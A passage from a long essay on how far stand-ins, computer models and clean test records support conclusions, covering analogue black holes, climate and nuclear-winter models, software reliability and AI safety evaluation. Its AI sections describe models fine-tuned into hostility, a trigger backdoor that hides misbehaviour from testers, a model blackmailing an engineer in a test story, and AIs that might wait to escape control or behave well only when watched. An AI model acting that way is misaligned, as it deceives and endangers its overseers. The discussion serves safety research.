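Even if Steinhauer's group did see the radiation, the shared equation alone does not make that observation evidence about black holes. Economists have applied ideas from quantum mechanics to financial transactions, but nobody expects to learn about share prices by experimenting on atoms.

In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2014), Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg argued that physicists can connect the two systems by arguing that the effect does not depend on what a system is made of (a universality argument). Unruh and Schützhold provided such an argument in 2005. They showed that, to a first approximation, the physics of the shortest waves does not affect Hawking radiation as long as these waves meet certain conditions, such as starting in their lowest energy state and changing only gradually. If black holes and condensates both meet the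 conditions, it doesn't matter that condensates consist of atoms and black holes of curved space.

Two of the three philosophers later joined Hartmann and Winsberg, the third, in turning the argument into a Bayesian model with four statements:

- X: physics at very short wavelengths does not significantly change Hawking radiation.
- M: Hawking's model is accurate enough for black holes.
- A: the matching model is accurate enough for the condensate.
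- E: experimenters observe the radiation in the condensate.

X makes both M and A more probable, and A makes E more probable. The model contains no other connection between the laboratory and the black hole. Observing E therefore raises the probability of A, which raises the probability of X, which raises the probability of M. X plays the part that smoking played between yellow fingers and heart disease, so the same formula applies:

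P(M | E) − P(M) = [P(M | X) − P(M | not-X)] × [P(X | E) − P(X)]

Suppose a physicist thinks X is 60% likely, and that M is 90% likely if X is true and 10% likely if X is false. The probability of M then starts at 58%. If the radiation is 1.9 times as likely when X is true as when it is false, observing it raises the probability of X to 74% and of M to 69%. Similar successes in a second, third and fourth medium would raise M to 78%, 83% and 86%, if the results depend on one another only through X. But no number of experiments could raise M above 90%, its probability if X is certain. Dardashti and colleagues proved that the support always has a limit of this kind. In their calculations, three or four kinds of stand-in provide almost all of the available support for M when the initial probability of X is above 50%.

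They also concluded that physicists learn more from a medium they understand less well, such as superfluid helium, because success there is less expected, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the radiation appears exactly when A is true, and A has a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.4 if X is false. Seeing the radiation then raises the probability of X from 60% to 75%. A physicist who was more confident of A because she gave it a probability of 0.95 if X is true would learn more, with X rising to 78%. One who was more confident because she gave A a probability of 0.6 if X is false would learn less, with X rising only to 67%. How much physicists learn about X depends on how many times more probable the radiation is if X is true than if X is false. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, add the practical objection that experimenters need to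 know a medium well to tell whether they are seeing Hawking radiation at all.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Crowther and colleagues think that no such experiment supports any claim about real black holes. They argue that an experiment on a condensate can support only the claim that anything our theory of black holes describes correctly will radiate. To conclude that real black holes radiate, we would also have to assume that the theory describes them correctly, which is what physicists hoped to learn by looking for the radiation. Crowther and colleagues also doubt that Unruh and Schützhold's conditions hold in nature. One condition gives certain frames of reference a special status at very small scales, and experiments suggest that no such frames exist.

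They think the Bayesian model makes the same assumption less openly, by linking X to M. They compare this to a dispute between two philosophers, one who thinks anything organised like a human mind is conscious and another who thinks this is almost certainly false. If they observe thousands of conscious humans, the model allows both to become more confident that the population of China, considered as one system, is conscious too. The second philosopher will object that observing individual humans has no bearing on that question.

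This philosopher believes that the first bracket in the formula is zero. Anyone who thinks M equally probable whether or not X is true will learn nothing about black holes from condensates, and experiments on them cannot show that this person is wrong. But most physicists have a reason to disagree, because short-wavelength physics is the best-known way in which Hawking's calculation could fail. If it turned out to be harmless, they should trust the calculation more. They need only assume that the calculation might be right. Crowther and colleagues are right that the size of the bracket has to come from somewhere other than the condensates. The condensates can still support M, but only up to a limit, since a physicist who gives M only 20% if X is true can never get above 20% this way.

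Nappo and Cangiotti object that the charge of circularity would rule out too much evidence. In 1610 Galileo inferred from dark, wavy lines on the Moon that it had mountains and valleys, because mountains on Earth cast similar shadows. He had to assume that light travels in straight lines on the Moon as it does on Earth, an assumption nobody had tested. Few people would conclude that the shadows were not evidence.

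### Ordinary analogy

Nappo and Cangiotti also find the universality argument weak. Unruh and Schützhold's result helps only if black holes meet its conditions, and Unruh and Schützhold admitted that exceptions "do not appear to be unphysical". Nappo and Cangiotti propose treating the experiments as ordinary arguments from analogy, like testing a drug on mice. They rely on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who held that a good analogy needs similarities that scientists can recognise beforehand and that are relevant to the predicted effect, and that there must be no known difference that would defeat the analogy.

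Physicists accept several similarities between black holes and flowing fluids whether or not they trust Hawking's calculation. Each has a stable horizon and waves with a top speed, and in each the usual description breaks down at short wavelengths. If the breakdown is harmless in the fluid, it is somewhat more likely to be harmless in the black hole. But this support is weaker than the support from experiments on mice, because mice and humans inherited much of their biology from common ancestors, while nobody knows of a common mechanism behind the two kinds of horizon. Repeating the experiment in other media adds little unless a new medium removes a particular difference between the stand-in and the black hole.

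The claim that there is no known critical difference is the weakest part of the case. Unruh has said that something could make black holes behave differently from every stand-in, but that it is hard to imagine what. This is a small no-alternatives argument, and the difficulty may reflect how little anyone knows about gravity at the Planck length.

Norton would ask for a particular fact connecting the two systems, not a general rule. The philosopher Paul Bartha defends a middle position, with "semi-formal" models made up of general tests that scientists need knowledge of the subject to apply. In Bartha's own model, researchers must first state how the known features of the stand-in are connected to the feature they want to predict, then check that nothing they know of would prevent the same connection from holding in the target. This can guide them before anyone has found the fact Norton asks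 for. Bartha thinks that passing these tests makes a hypothesis plausible enough to take seriously, but that the analogy alone doesn't confirm it. Dardashti and colleagues reply that an experiment, unlike an argument from existing knowledge, produces new evidence.

Bartha's tests also apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI training with evolution, which treats evolution as a stand-in. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only an animal's genes, not what it learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network that controls the AI's behaviour. They think childhood learning is a better comparison, and that someone raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. This difference concerns the step that the comparison with evolution relies on, so it weakens the analogy considerably. But children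 are also only stand-ins, and unlike AIs, they have the same kind of brain as the people who teach them.

### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel described a more general difficulty, which he called the extrapolator's circle. To know that mice are a good guide to a poison's effects on people, it seems we must already know those effects, in which case we would not need to experiment on mice.

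His solution is to compare only the steps where the two systems are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Toxicologists found that the liver turns aflatoxin into a more dangerous substance, and that mice have an enzyme that quickly makes this substance harmless. They could then examine human liver cells without giving anyone the poison. These cells are much worse at making the substance harmless, which suggested that people are more like rats.

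Steel's method requires some access to the target. The dam engineers had it, because the clay they pressed came from under the dam itself. For black holes, nobody can examine the relevant step, which is what happens to the shortest waves near the horizon. A future AI does not exist yet, so researchers cannot take a sample from it.

### AI systems trained to have a fault

AI researchers use "model organism", a term from biology, for an AI system that they deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study the fault. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should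 enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none.

Two comparisons helped identify the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become hostile. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. So the insecure code alone did not produce the hostility, and the apparent intention behind it mattered. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. The model gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know about the trigger could have concluded that the model was safe.

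In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced similar behaviour by training models on bad medical advice and other harmful material. The behaviour appeared in three families of models, some of them very small, which makes the result less likely to be a peculiarity of GPT-4o. But today's language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, so the three families are far from independent stand-ins, and a future AI built differently might share none of these features.

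Researchers can plant a fault in a stand-in system to prove that the fault is possible and to test methods for detecting or removing it. These experiments cannot show how often the fault arises by accident, because the researchers put it there. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arose during ordinary training.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AIs "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming, and they call for proper control conditions and hypotheses stated in advance.

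The criticism applies most strongly to single dramatic transcripts, such as one in which a model blackmails an engineer in an invented story. Betley's experiment is less vulnerable to it because it had control groups and counted answers. But it mostly measured what the model wrote. A model that writes that AIs should enslave people may be writing lines for a fictional villain, and it would take further experiments to show whether it also acts on them when it can.

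### Whether good training carries over

If bad habits can spread from code to conversation, good ones might spread too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour almost to zero when the model itself faced fictional dilemmas, a very different task. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

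Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful, because it improved the model's score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. A stand-in is a poor guide once developers have trained for it directly.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less hopeful overall. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. The two reports are compatible, since a few methods can work well while most do not. Together they are evidence against assuming that good behaviour in training always carries over or that it never does. Neither report concerns an AI that could overpower its developers.

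### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares think this last gap is the hardest part of the problem. An AI before the gap is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, while a superintelligence after it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try". On this view, every present-day AI is a stand-in that differs from the target in the most important respect, because it would gain nothing by turning on people.

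Barnett and colleagues reply that there is unlikely to be a sharp line between before and after. If people used genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent, the later generations might be able to defeat everyone else, but people could notice and correct problems at many stages along the way. They also point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AIs to go through a similar stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They add that OpenAI made its models far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them.

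That record is less helpful than it looks, because all of those models came before the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares, too, would expect fixes to work on systems that cannot resist. They compare advanced AIs to captive dragons, which would turn on their keepers once fully grown, however fast they had grown. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows how they behave. The objection is fair, but it does not show that slow growth would help. Intermediate stages are useful only if behaviour at one stage is a good guide to behaviour at the next and engineers have time to act on what they see. An AI that went from harmless to overwhelming in a month would pass through every stage in between, but perhaps too quickly for anyone to respond.

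Developers could gather evidence on the dispute by testing whether safety methods still work on more capable models. They could settle on a method using one generation of models, publish a forecast of how the next generation will behave, and then apply the method unchanged. Barnett's side would gain support if the forecasts stayed accurate over several large increases in ability. Yudkowsky's side would gain support if the forecasts got worse as the models became more capable, and especially if models began to behave well only when observed.

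It would also help to study AIs that have, or believe they have, a real opportunity to escape control. An AI of moderate ability that is waiting for a good moment should sometimes misjudge when that moment has come. Suppose it would act too early in one of every 1,000 tempting situations. The chance of seeing no attempt in 10,000 independent situations would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that it was not waiting. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, so 10,000 trials might provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. A model that recognised the situations as staged would also have no reason to act.

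Researchers can plant faults in models to learn how far to trust a test that finds none. One team could give some models a hidden trigger, as Betley's group did, and another could try to find it without knowing which models had one. Finding no fault in a new model would be informative if the second team had found 95 of 100 planted faults, but would mean little if it had found only 20. These detection rates would apply fully only to faults like the planted ones, and an AI more capable than its testers might hide its faults in ways that nobody had thought to imitate.

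## Computer models of events that cannot be staged

A burning city and the atmosphere above it would not fit in any laboratory, so scientists study events on that scale with computer models. These typically divide air, water or rock into a grid of cells and calculate step by step how conditions in each cell change. A modeller can simulate a nuclear war in January and then the same war in July. But a model includes only the processes that people wrote into it, whereas a real experiment can reveal one that nobody had thought of, as the Castle Bravo test did with lithium-7.

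### Why nobody can verify a model of the Earth

In the early 1990s American officials were considering burying nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and they needed models to predict how radioactive material would behave in the ground. The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994) that nobody can establish this for any model of a natural system.

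To verify a claim is to show that it is true. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in 1994 that, outside logic and mathematics, this is possible only in a closed system, where nothing left out of the claim can affect the outcome. Suppose a woman says that she will stay at home and work if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds that she has gone out because her mother has died. She meant what she said, but her statement did not cover everything that could happen. Natural systems are always open in this way. A groundwater model, for example, needs figures for how easily water passes through blocks of rock that may be kilometres wide, but geologists usually measure much smaller samples and never measure every block.

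A model whose output disagrees with observations has something wrong in it or its inputs, but one whose output agrees may still be wrong, because different models can give the same output and two mistakes in one model can cancel out. Suppose that greenhouse gases trap an extra 3 watts per square metre, that factory haze reflects some sunlight, and that the world has warmed by 1 °C. In one model the haze reflects 1 watt, and each of the remaining 2 watts causes half a degree of warming. In another the haze reflects 2 watts, and the remaining watt causes a full degree. Both models reproduce the observed 1 °C of warming. If the factories then stop producing haze, the first model predicts total warming of 1.5 °C and the second predicts 3 °C.

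An error too small to notice when a model is checked against past data can also grow over a long forecast. If a model of a waste site uses a growth rate that is off by 0.1% a year, its answer will be off by 2% after twenty years and by a factor of about 22,000 after ten thousand years.

Oreskes and her co-authors concluded that observations can only partially confirm a model and can never prove it. They are right, but the same is true of eclipse predictions. The solar system is also an open system, since an unknown object could pass through it and disturb the Moon, yet astronomers have excellent reasons to trust their eclipse tables for 2027. The impossibility of verification therefore doesn't help us decide which models to trust, or for what.

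### Good enough for one job

In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that when a climate model's output fits the data, the fit might confirm that the model is adequate for a particular purpose, meaning that people who use it in a certain way are very likely to get what they need from it. There is little point in trying to confirm that the model is true, because it is already known to be false in many details. It simplifies clouds, for example, and leaves out anything much smaller than a grid cell.

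Forecasters can directly test a model that predicts whether a hurricane will push the sea above a dangerous level within 48 hours, by comparing its forecasts with what happened in many storms. Engineers would not cause leaks from a nuclear reactor to test a model of how they spread. They can check how well the model predicts the spread of other substances in other places, but success on flat ground is only weak evidence that it will work for a reactor surrounded by hills.

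A model can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. Some climate models in the recent CMIP6 generation estimated much more future warming than decades of earlier research had. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* recounts how climate scientists gave some of these models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

Parker's approach makes a model harder to assess, because a good general record is no longer enough. Often nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for predicting a distant event accurately. In those cases, some philosophers would use the model only to show what is possible.

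A model's good fit to past data is weak evidence that the model is adequate, partly because modellers adjust uncertain numbers until the output matches the observations. Some hydrologists tune a model this way on half of the data and "verify" it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues pointed out that the model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust the numbers again, and the supposed test becomes more tuning. They called the result "forced empirical adequacy".

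*Climate models, calibration, and confirmation* (2013) argues on Bayesian grounds that the same data can both tune a model and confirm it, much as Marsha's measurement supported the hypothesis she built from it. If one model can match the record with plausible settings and another cannot match it with any, the record favours the first. But in the haze example both models match the record, so tuning does not settle which one to use, and their forecasts differ.

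Computer models can agree and still be wrong, because they may contain the same faulty formula. Safety arguments that share a false assumption have the same problem.

### Testing a prediction part by part

Engineers often have to predict things they cannot measure beforehand. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) sets out a procedure for doing so. It starts from a theory that nobody seriously doubts in the circumstances, such as the conservation of energy. The theory is rarely enough by itself, so engineers add less reliable "embedded models", such as a formula for how a material stretches or how fast a chemical reacts.

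Their example is a weight on a spring, with a damper that slows it down, as a shock absorber does in a car:

mass × acceleration = spring force + damper force

This is Newton's second law, which is not in doubt here. The embedded models are the formulas for the two forces, −kx for the spring and −cv for the damper, where x is the weight's position, v is its velocity, and k and c are numbers the engineers have to estimate. The engineers have recorded the positions of weights of 1 and 2 units once a second for eight seconds, and they want to predict the top speed of a weight of 5 units.

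The engineers first use data to estimate k and c, along with the uncertainty in each. They then check whether the observations are plausible outcomes of the model, and reject it if an observation falls among, say, the least plausible 5% or 1%. Passing this check shows only that the engineers have failed to find a fault, which is not enough to make the model fit for prediction. So they also ask whether their tests could have revealed the faults that matter most.

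Part of this check is to make sure that each embedded model stays within the range in which it has been tested. A new building may have a shape that nobody has tried, but the formula for its steel depends on local conditions, such as each piece's stretch and temperature, and engineers may have tested steel under all of those. The model as a whole can therefore be applied to new conditions while its less reliable parts stay within their tested ranges.

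Engineers also have to check that the tests are sensitive to the quantities that most affect the prediction. Suppose that doubling an uncertain quantity would change the prediction by 50% but the test result by only 1%, and that the test's measurement error is 5%. The model would then pass even if the value used for that quantity were badly wrong. In Mayo's terms, the test would not be severe. Unless the engineers know the value from another reliable source, they should not trust the prediction.

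Experiments on something close to the whole system are more expensive and rarer than simple experiments on single parts. Oliver and colleagues recommend using the simple experiments mainly to estimate numerical values and the complex ones to test whether the parts still behave as expected when they work together. In one version of their example, somebody notices that the damper gets warm as it moves, which probably changes how strongly its fluid resists. Engineers who tested the damper only in short bursts might have missed this.

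If nobody had noticed the warmth, and no test had run long enough for it to matter, the prediction could have passed every check and still been wrong. The engineers could not have discovered that their tests were inadequate, because a sensitivity check covers only what is in the model. The designers of Castle Bravo could have varied every number in a model that left out lithium-7's reaction without learning that the reaction mattered. Oliver and colleagues accept that their procedure cannot detect an unrecognised phenomenon of this kind. Experiments on the system itself offer the best chance of finding one, but nobody can run them for an unprecedented catastrophe.

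### How past climate projections fared

Some climate forecasts are now old enough to check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the global temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observations, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

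A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because its authors guessed wrongly about future emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather's team calculated how much each model warmed for a given change in forcing, which is the extra energy that human activity adds to the climate system, in watts per square metre. They expressed the result as the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, which adds about 3.7 watts:

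implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Measured by warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations. The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen's group at NASA published in 1988, which overestimated warming by about 54%. Its forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model overestimated warming per unit of forcing by roughly a fifth, which is within the uncertainty.

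The team applied the same correction to every projection, and it turned one success, a projection from 1970, into a failure. This makes the correction harder to dismiss as an excuse invented after the event, like the adjustments that Lakatos complained about. The corrected score tests a conditional prediction about how much the world warms if forcing rises by a certain amount. The uncorrected score tests the prediction of the actual climate, and someone who had used the 1988 scenario to plan for 2017 would have been misled, whatever the reason.

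Some of the successes were partly lucky. In several models from the 1970s, the air responds to extra energy at once. This leaves out the heat that the oceans slowly absorb and so exaggerates the warming. The same models included no human influence except carbon dioxide, which made the total forcing too low. In at least four projections the two errors roughly cancelled, so those models matched one another and the measured temperatures despite sharing both mistakes.

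The overall record is still impressive, especially as many people in the early 1970s thought that the world had been cooling for decades. RealClimate (2019), a website on climate science, concluded that the record should make people more confident that current models are right mostly for the right reasons. That conclusion is fair for average global temperature over a few decades of gradually rising forcing, but less clear for conditions further off. Hausfather's correction assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, which physicists expect only while forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean's temperature stays about the same. Hausfather and colleagues found that the method worked poorly for a scenario in which forcing stopped rising after 2000. The comparison also did not test forecasts of rainfall or ice sheets, and a model that correctly predicts the first degree of warming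 could still miss an effect that begins at the fourth.

### Nuclear winter as a chain of claims

For a nuclear winter to occur, bombs would have to set cities on fire, the fires would have to produce a great deal of soot, and the soot would have to reach the stratosphere, stay there and block enough sunlight to cool the ground. The studies of the 1980s predicted that a war between the superpowers could disrupt farming for several years, even in countries that took no part. But SCOPE's *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust*, part of an international assessment from that decade, warned that quantitative information about mass fires was "largely lacking", even though many cities had burned in the Second World War.

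How long smoke stays in the atmosphere depends heavily on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove most particles within about a week. The stratosphere begins 7 to 20 kilometres up, depending on latitude, and has almost no rain, so particles can stay there for a year or more. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, gives an estimated height of 9 to 12 kilometres for the smoke over Hamburg after the firestorm of July 1943, but notes that such wartime observations are sparse.

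In early 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf and cooled the region, but nearly all of it stayed in the lower atmosphere, and the predicted disruption in Asia did not occur. Sagan later admitted that he had not stressed enough how uncertain the calculations were.

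The Kuwait fires showed that a huge amount of soot does not change the world's climate if it stays low. They also gave people a reason to trust Sagan's judgement about rising smoke a little less. But the wells burned as hundreds of separate fires, while fires in a city can merge into a firestorm with a single powerful column of rising air. Scattered wells would probably have produced low smoke whether or not smoke from burning cities would rise higher, so the Kuwait fires are only modest evidence about what would happen in cities.

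Wildfires in British Columbia in 2017 gave scientists a better test of one link. In the 1980s researchers had predicted that sunlight would heat dark smoke and make it rise further, a process called self-lofting. The Canadian smoke did this and climbed well into the stratosphere. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months. Self-lofting was therefore a successful novel prediction. The exact speed of the Canadian plume is weaker evidence, because Pengfei Yu and his colleagues used it to estimate how much soot the plume contained, choosing the amount that made their simulated plume rise at the observed speed. They estimated about 6,000 tons of soot in 300,000 tons of smoke, according to Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*.

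Researchers also used the Canadian smoke to correct the models. It remained in the stratosphere for more than eight months, but Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating* reports that this was around 40% less than the researchers had first calculated, because chemical reactions destroyed some of it. A nuclear winter might therefore be somewhat shorter than earlier models suggested. How much shorter depends on the smoke's composition, because the reactions mainly break down organic material, and city smoke should contain a larger share of soot than forest smoke. Yu estimated the amount of Canadian smoke at roughly one ten-thousandth of what a nuclear war would produce, far too little to test any effect on the climate.

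### The dispute over fuel and soot

The wildfires could not show how much soot a burning city would produce. The National Academies review calculates emissions by multiplying four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned

If a model multiplies four estimates that are each typically out by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result will typically be out by a factor of about four. If all the errors go the same way, it will be out by a factor of sixteen.

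Estimates of fuel alone vary widely. Some nuclear winter studies assumed about 11 tonnes of fuel per person. A later study of Washington, DC, found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes per person, depending on land use. The area burned is also hard to predict. The fire in Nagasaki burned about a quarter as much area as the one in Hiroshima, perhaps because hills shielded parts of the city and there was less to burn.

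In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated how fire would spread and smoke would rise after a nuclear explosion in a city. They found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere than Alan Robock, Brian Toon and other nuclear winter researchers had estimated. Their opponents objected that the simulation contained too little fuel. With far more fuel, the Los Alamos model did produce a firestorm, but only about a tenth of the fuel burned. The Los Alamos team argued that the blast would flatten concrete buildings, which do not burn readily in any case. One critic suspected that the simulation stopped too soon, since much of the fuel might burn later and smoke can take days to rise into the stratosphere.

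The two sides disagree about what goes into the model, so neither can settle the dispute by pointing to its model's general quality. Evidence from wildfires cannot settle it either, because forests contain no concrete. The cities of the 1940s may also be poor guides, because construction materials and fire safety have since changed. Moisture in the smoke makes prediction harder, because when it condenses it releases heat that can lift the plume several kilometres, but the resulting rain also washes soot out. The National Academies review lists this removal by rain as a major unknown.

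How much the dispute matters depends on the size of the war. Smoke with an optical depth of τ, a standard measure of opacity, lets through a fraction e^−τ of direct sunlight. Doubling τ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the share blocked from about 10% to 18%, while doubling it from 4 to 8 raises the share only from 98% to 99.97%, although the darkness would last longer. A twofold error in the soot estimate could therefore almost double the dimming predicted after a small war but would hardly change the initial dimming predicted after an enormous one. Today's arsenals are much smaller than those of the 1980s, so the uncertain early links matter more now.

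### The National Academies' assessment

The review appeared on 25 June 2025. Its committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how much any of these scenarios would cool the world. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided.

The committee judged scientists' ability to simulate the climate to be "relatively robust". It had much less confidence in the other steps in the National Academies' analysis, particularly how many weapons countries would use, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. By Parker's standard, current climate models may be adequate for estimating roughly how much the world would cool if a given amount of soot reached the stratosphere, but not for predicting the effects of a particular war, because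 nobody can estimate with much confidence how much soot it would put there.

Even the climate part of nuclear winter predictions has weaknesses. Predictions of how the oceans would respond rely on a single model, so nobody knows whether other models would give similar results. Models of marine life use settings chosen for present-day conditions, which may not hold if sunlight suddenly falls. Biologists also cannot just reverse their findings on global warming, because a nuclear winter, unlike slow warming, would not give species and farmers time to adapt.

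The committee called for several groups to run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do. Those working on each link would pass a range of results to those working on the next, to show where the uncertainty came from. The committee also asked for better maps of the fuel in cities and more measurements of smoke from urban fires. Researchers can do this work without a war, but they will still have no data on a modern city hit by several warheads at once, where one explosion might spread or blow out the fires started by another.

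## What a record without a catastrophe shows

No country has attacked another with a nuclear weapon since August 1945. This record comes from the target system itself, the real world of governments, missiles and crises, rather than from a computer model or a stand-in experiment. Even so, it is weaker evidence that nuclear war is very unlikely than many people think. If the risk of an attack had been 1% in each of the eighty years from 1946 to 2025, the chance of getting through all of them without one would still have been about 45%.

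### The arithmetic of zero failures

Suppose that a system has the same probability p of failing each time somebody uses it, and that the uses are independent. The probability of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

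p ≈ 3/n

If a system's true failure rate were above 1%, it would get through 300 uses without a failure less than 5% of the time, so a record of 300 clean uses puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number of clean trials needed for a 1% bound as 299. In Mayo's terms, 300 clean uses are a severe test of the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but they barely test the claim that it is below one in a million, because a system that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass 99.7% of the time.

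By the same standard, eighty years without a nuclear attack rule out only yearly risks above about 3.7%. A yearly risk of 3.7% would make an attack within a century about 98% likely.

When engineers count hours of operation instead of separate uses, they set e^(−λt) = 0.05, where λ is the failure rate per hour and t is the number of failure-free hours, and get t ≈ 3/λ. Civil aviation usually requires the most critical equipment to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

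The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and this system is only one of many critical systems on board.

### Two warnings about software

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if a program has run for t hours without failing, a Bayesian with no prior opinion about it should put the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing at t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a one in a million chance of running for another billion. Someone who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that the program will probably last a million hours must have almost believed it before the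 test.

Fixing faults as they appear improves software's reliability less and less. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but this took almost twelve times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running time. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for showing that complex software meets such extreme requirements.

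The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli liked neither of the options they saw for engineers, which were to weaken the requirements or to give up measuring whether software met them.

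Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. More simulated testing makes the statistics less of an obstacle, but engineers then have to worry more about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect, and that they had never set a fixed number, although many readers believed they had.

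### Clean tests of AI models

AI developers have the same difficulty with rare misbehaviour, because the rarer it is, the less they learn from not seeing it. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, calculates likelihood ratios for a model that passes a test of 520 harmful prompts without one bad answer. If the model's rate of bad answers is either 1% or 0.5%, the result favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to one. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to one.

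A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. Suppose that a skilled team can make a dangerous model misbehave 90% of the time but succeeds against a safe model only 10% of the time. A single failed attempt is then evidence of safety, because it is nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If the team succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failed attempt is not evidence either way.

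In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to make OpenAI's tests resemble ordinary use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Models are also less likely to recognise this kind of test. A detector based on one of OpenAI's models classified about 99% or more of the material from older kinds of test as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

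After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 sampled items from real use for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The formula 3/n would give an upper bound of about 0.0004%, but they claimed to rule out only new kinds more common than about 0.003%, because they assumed that their search would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

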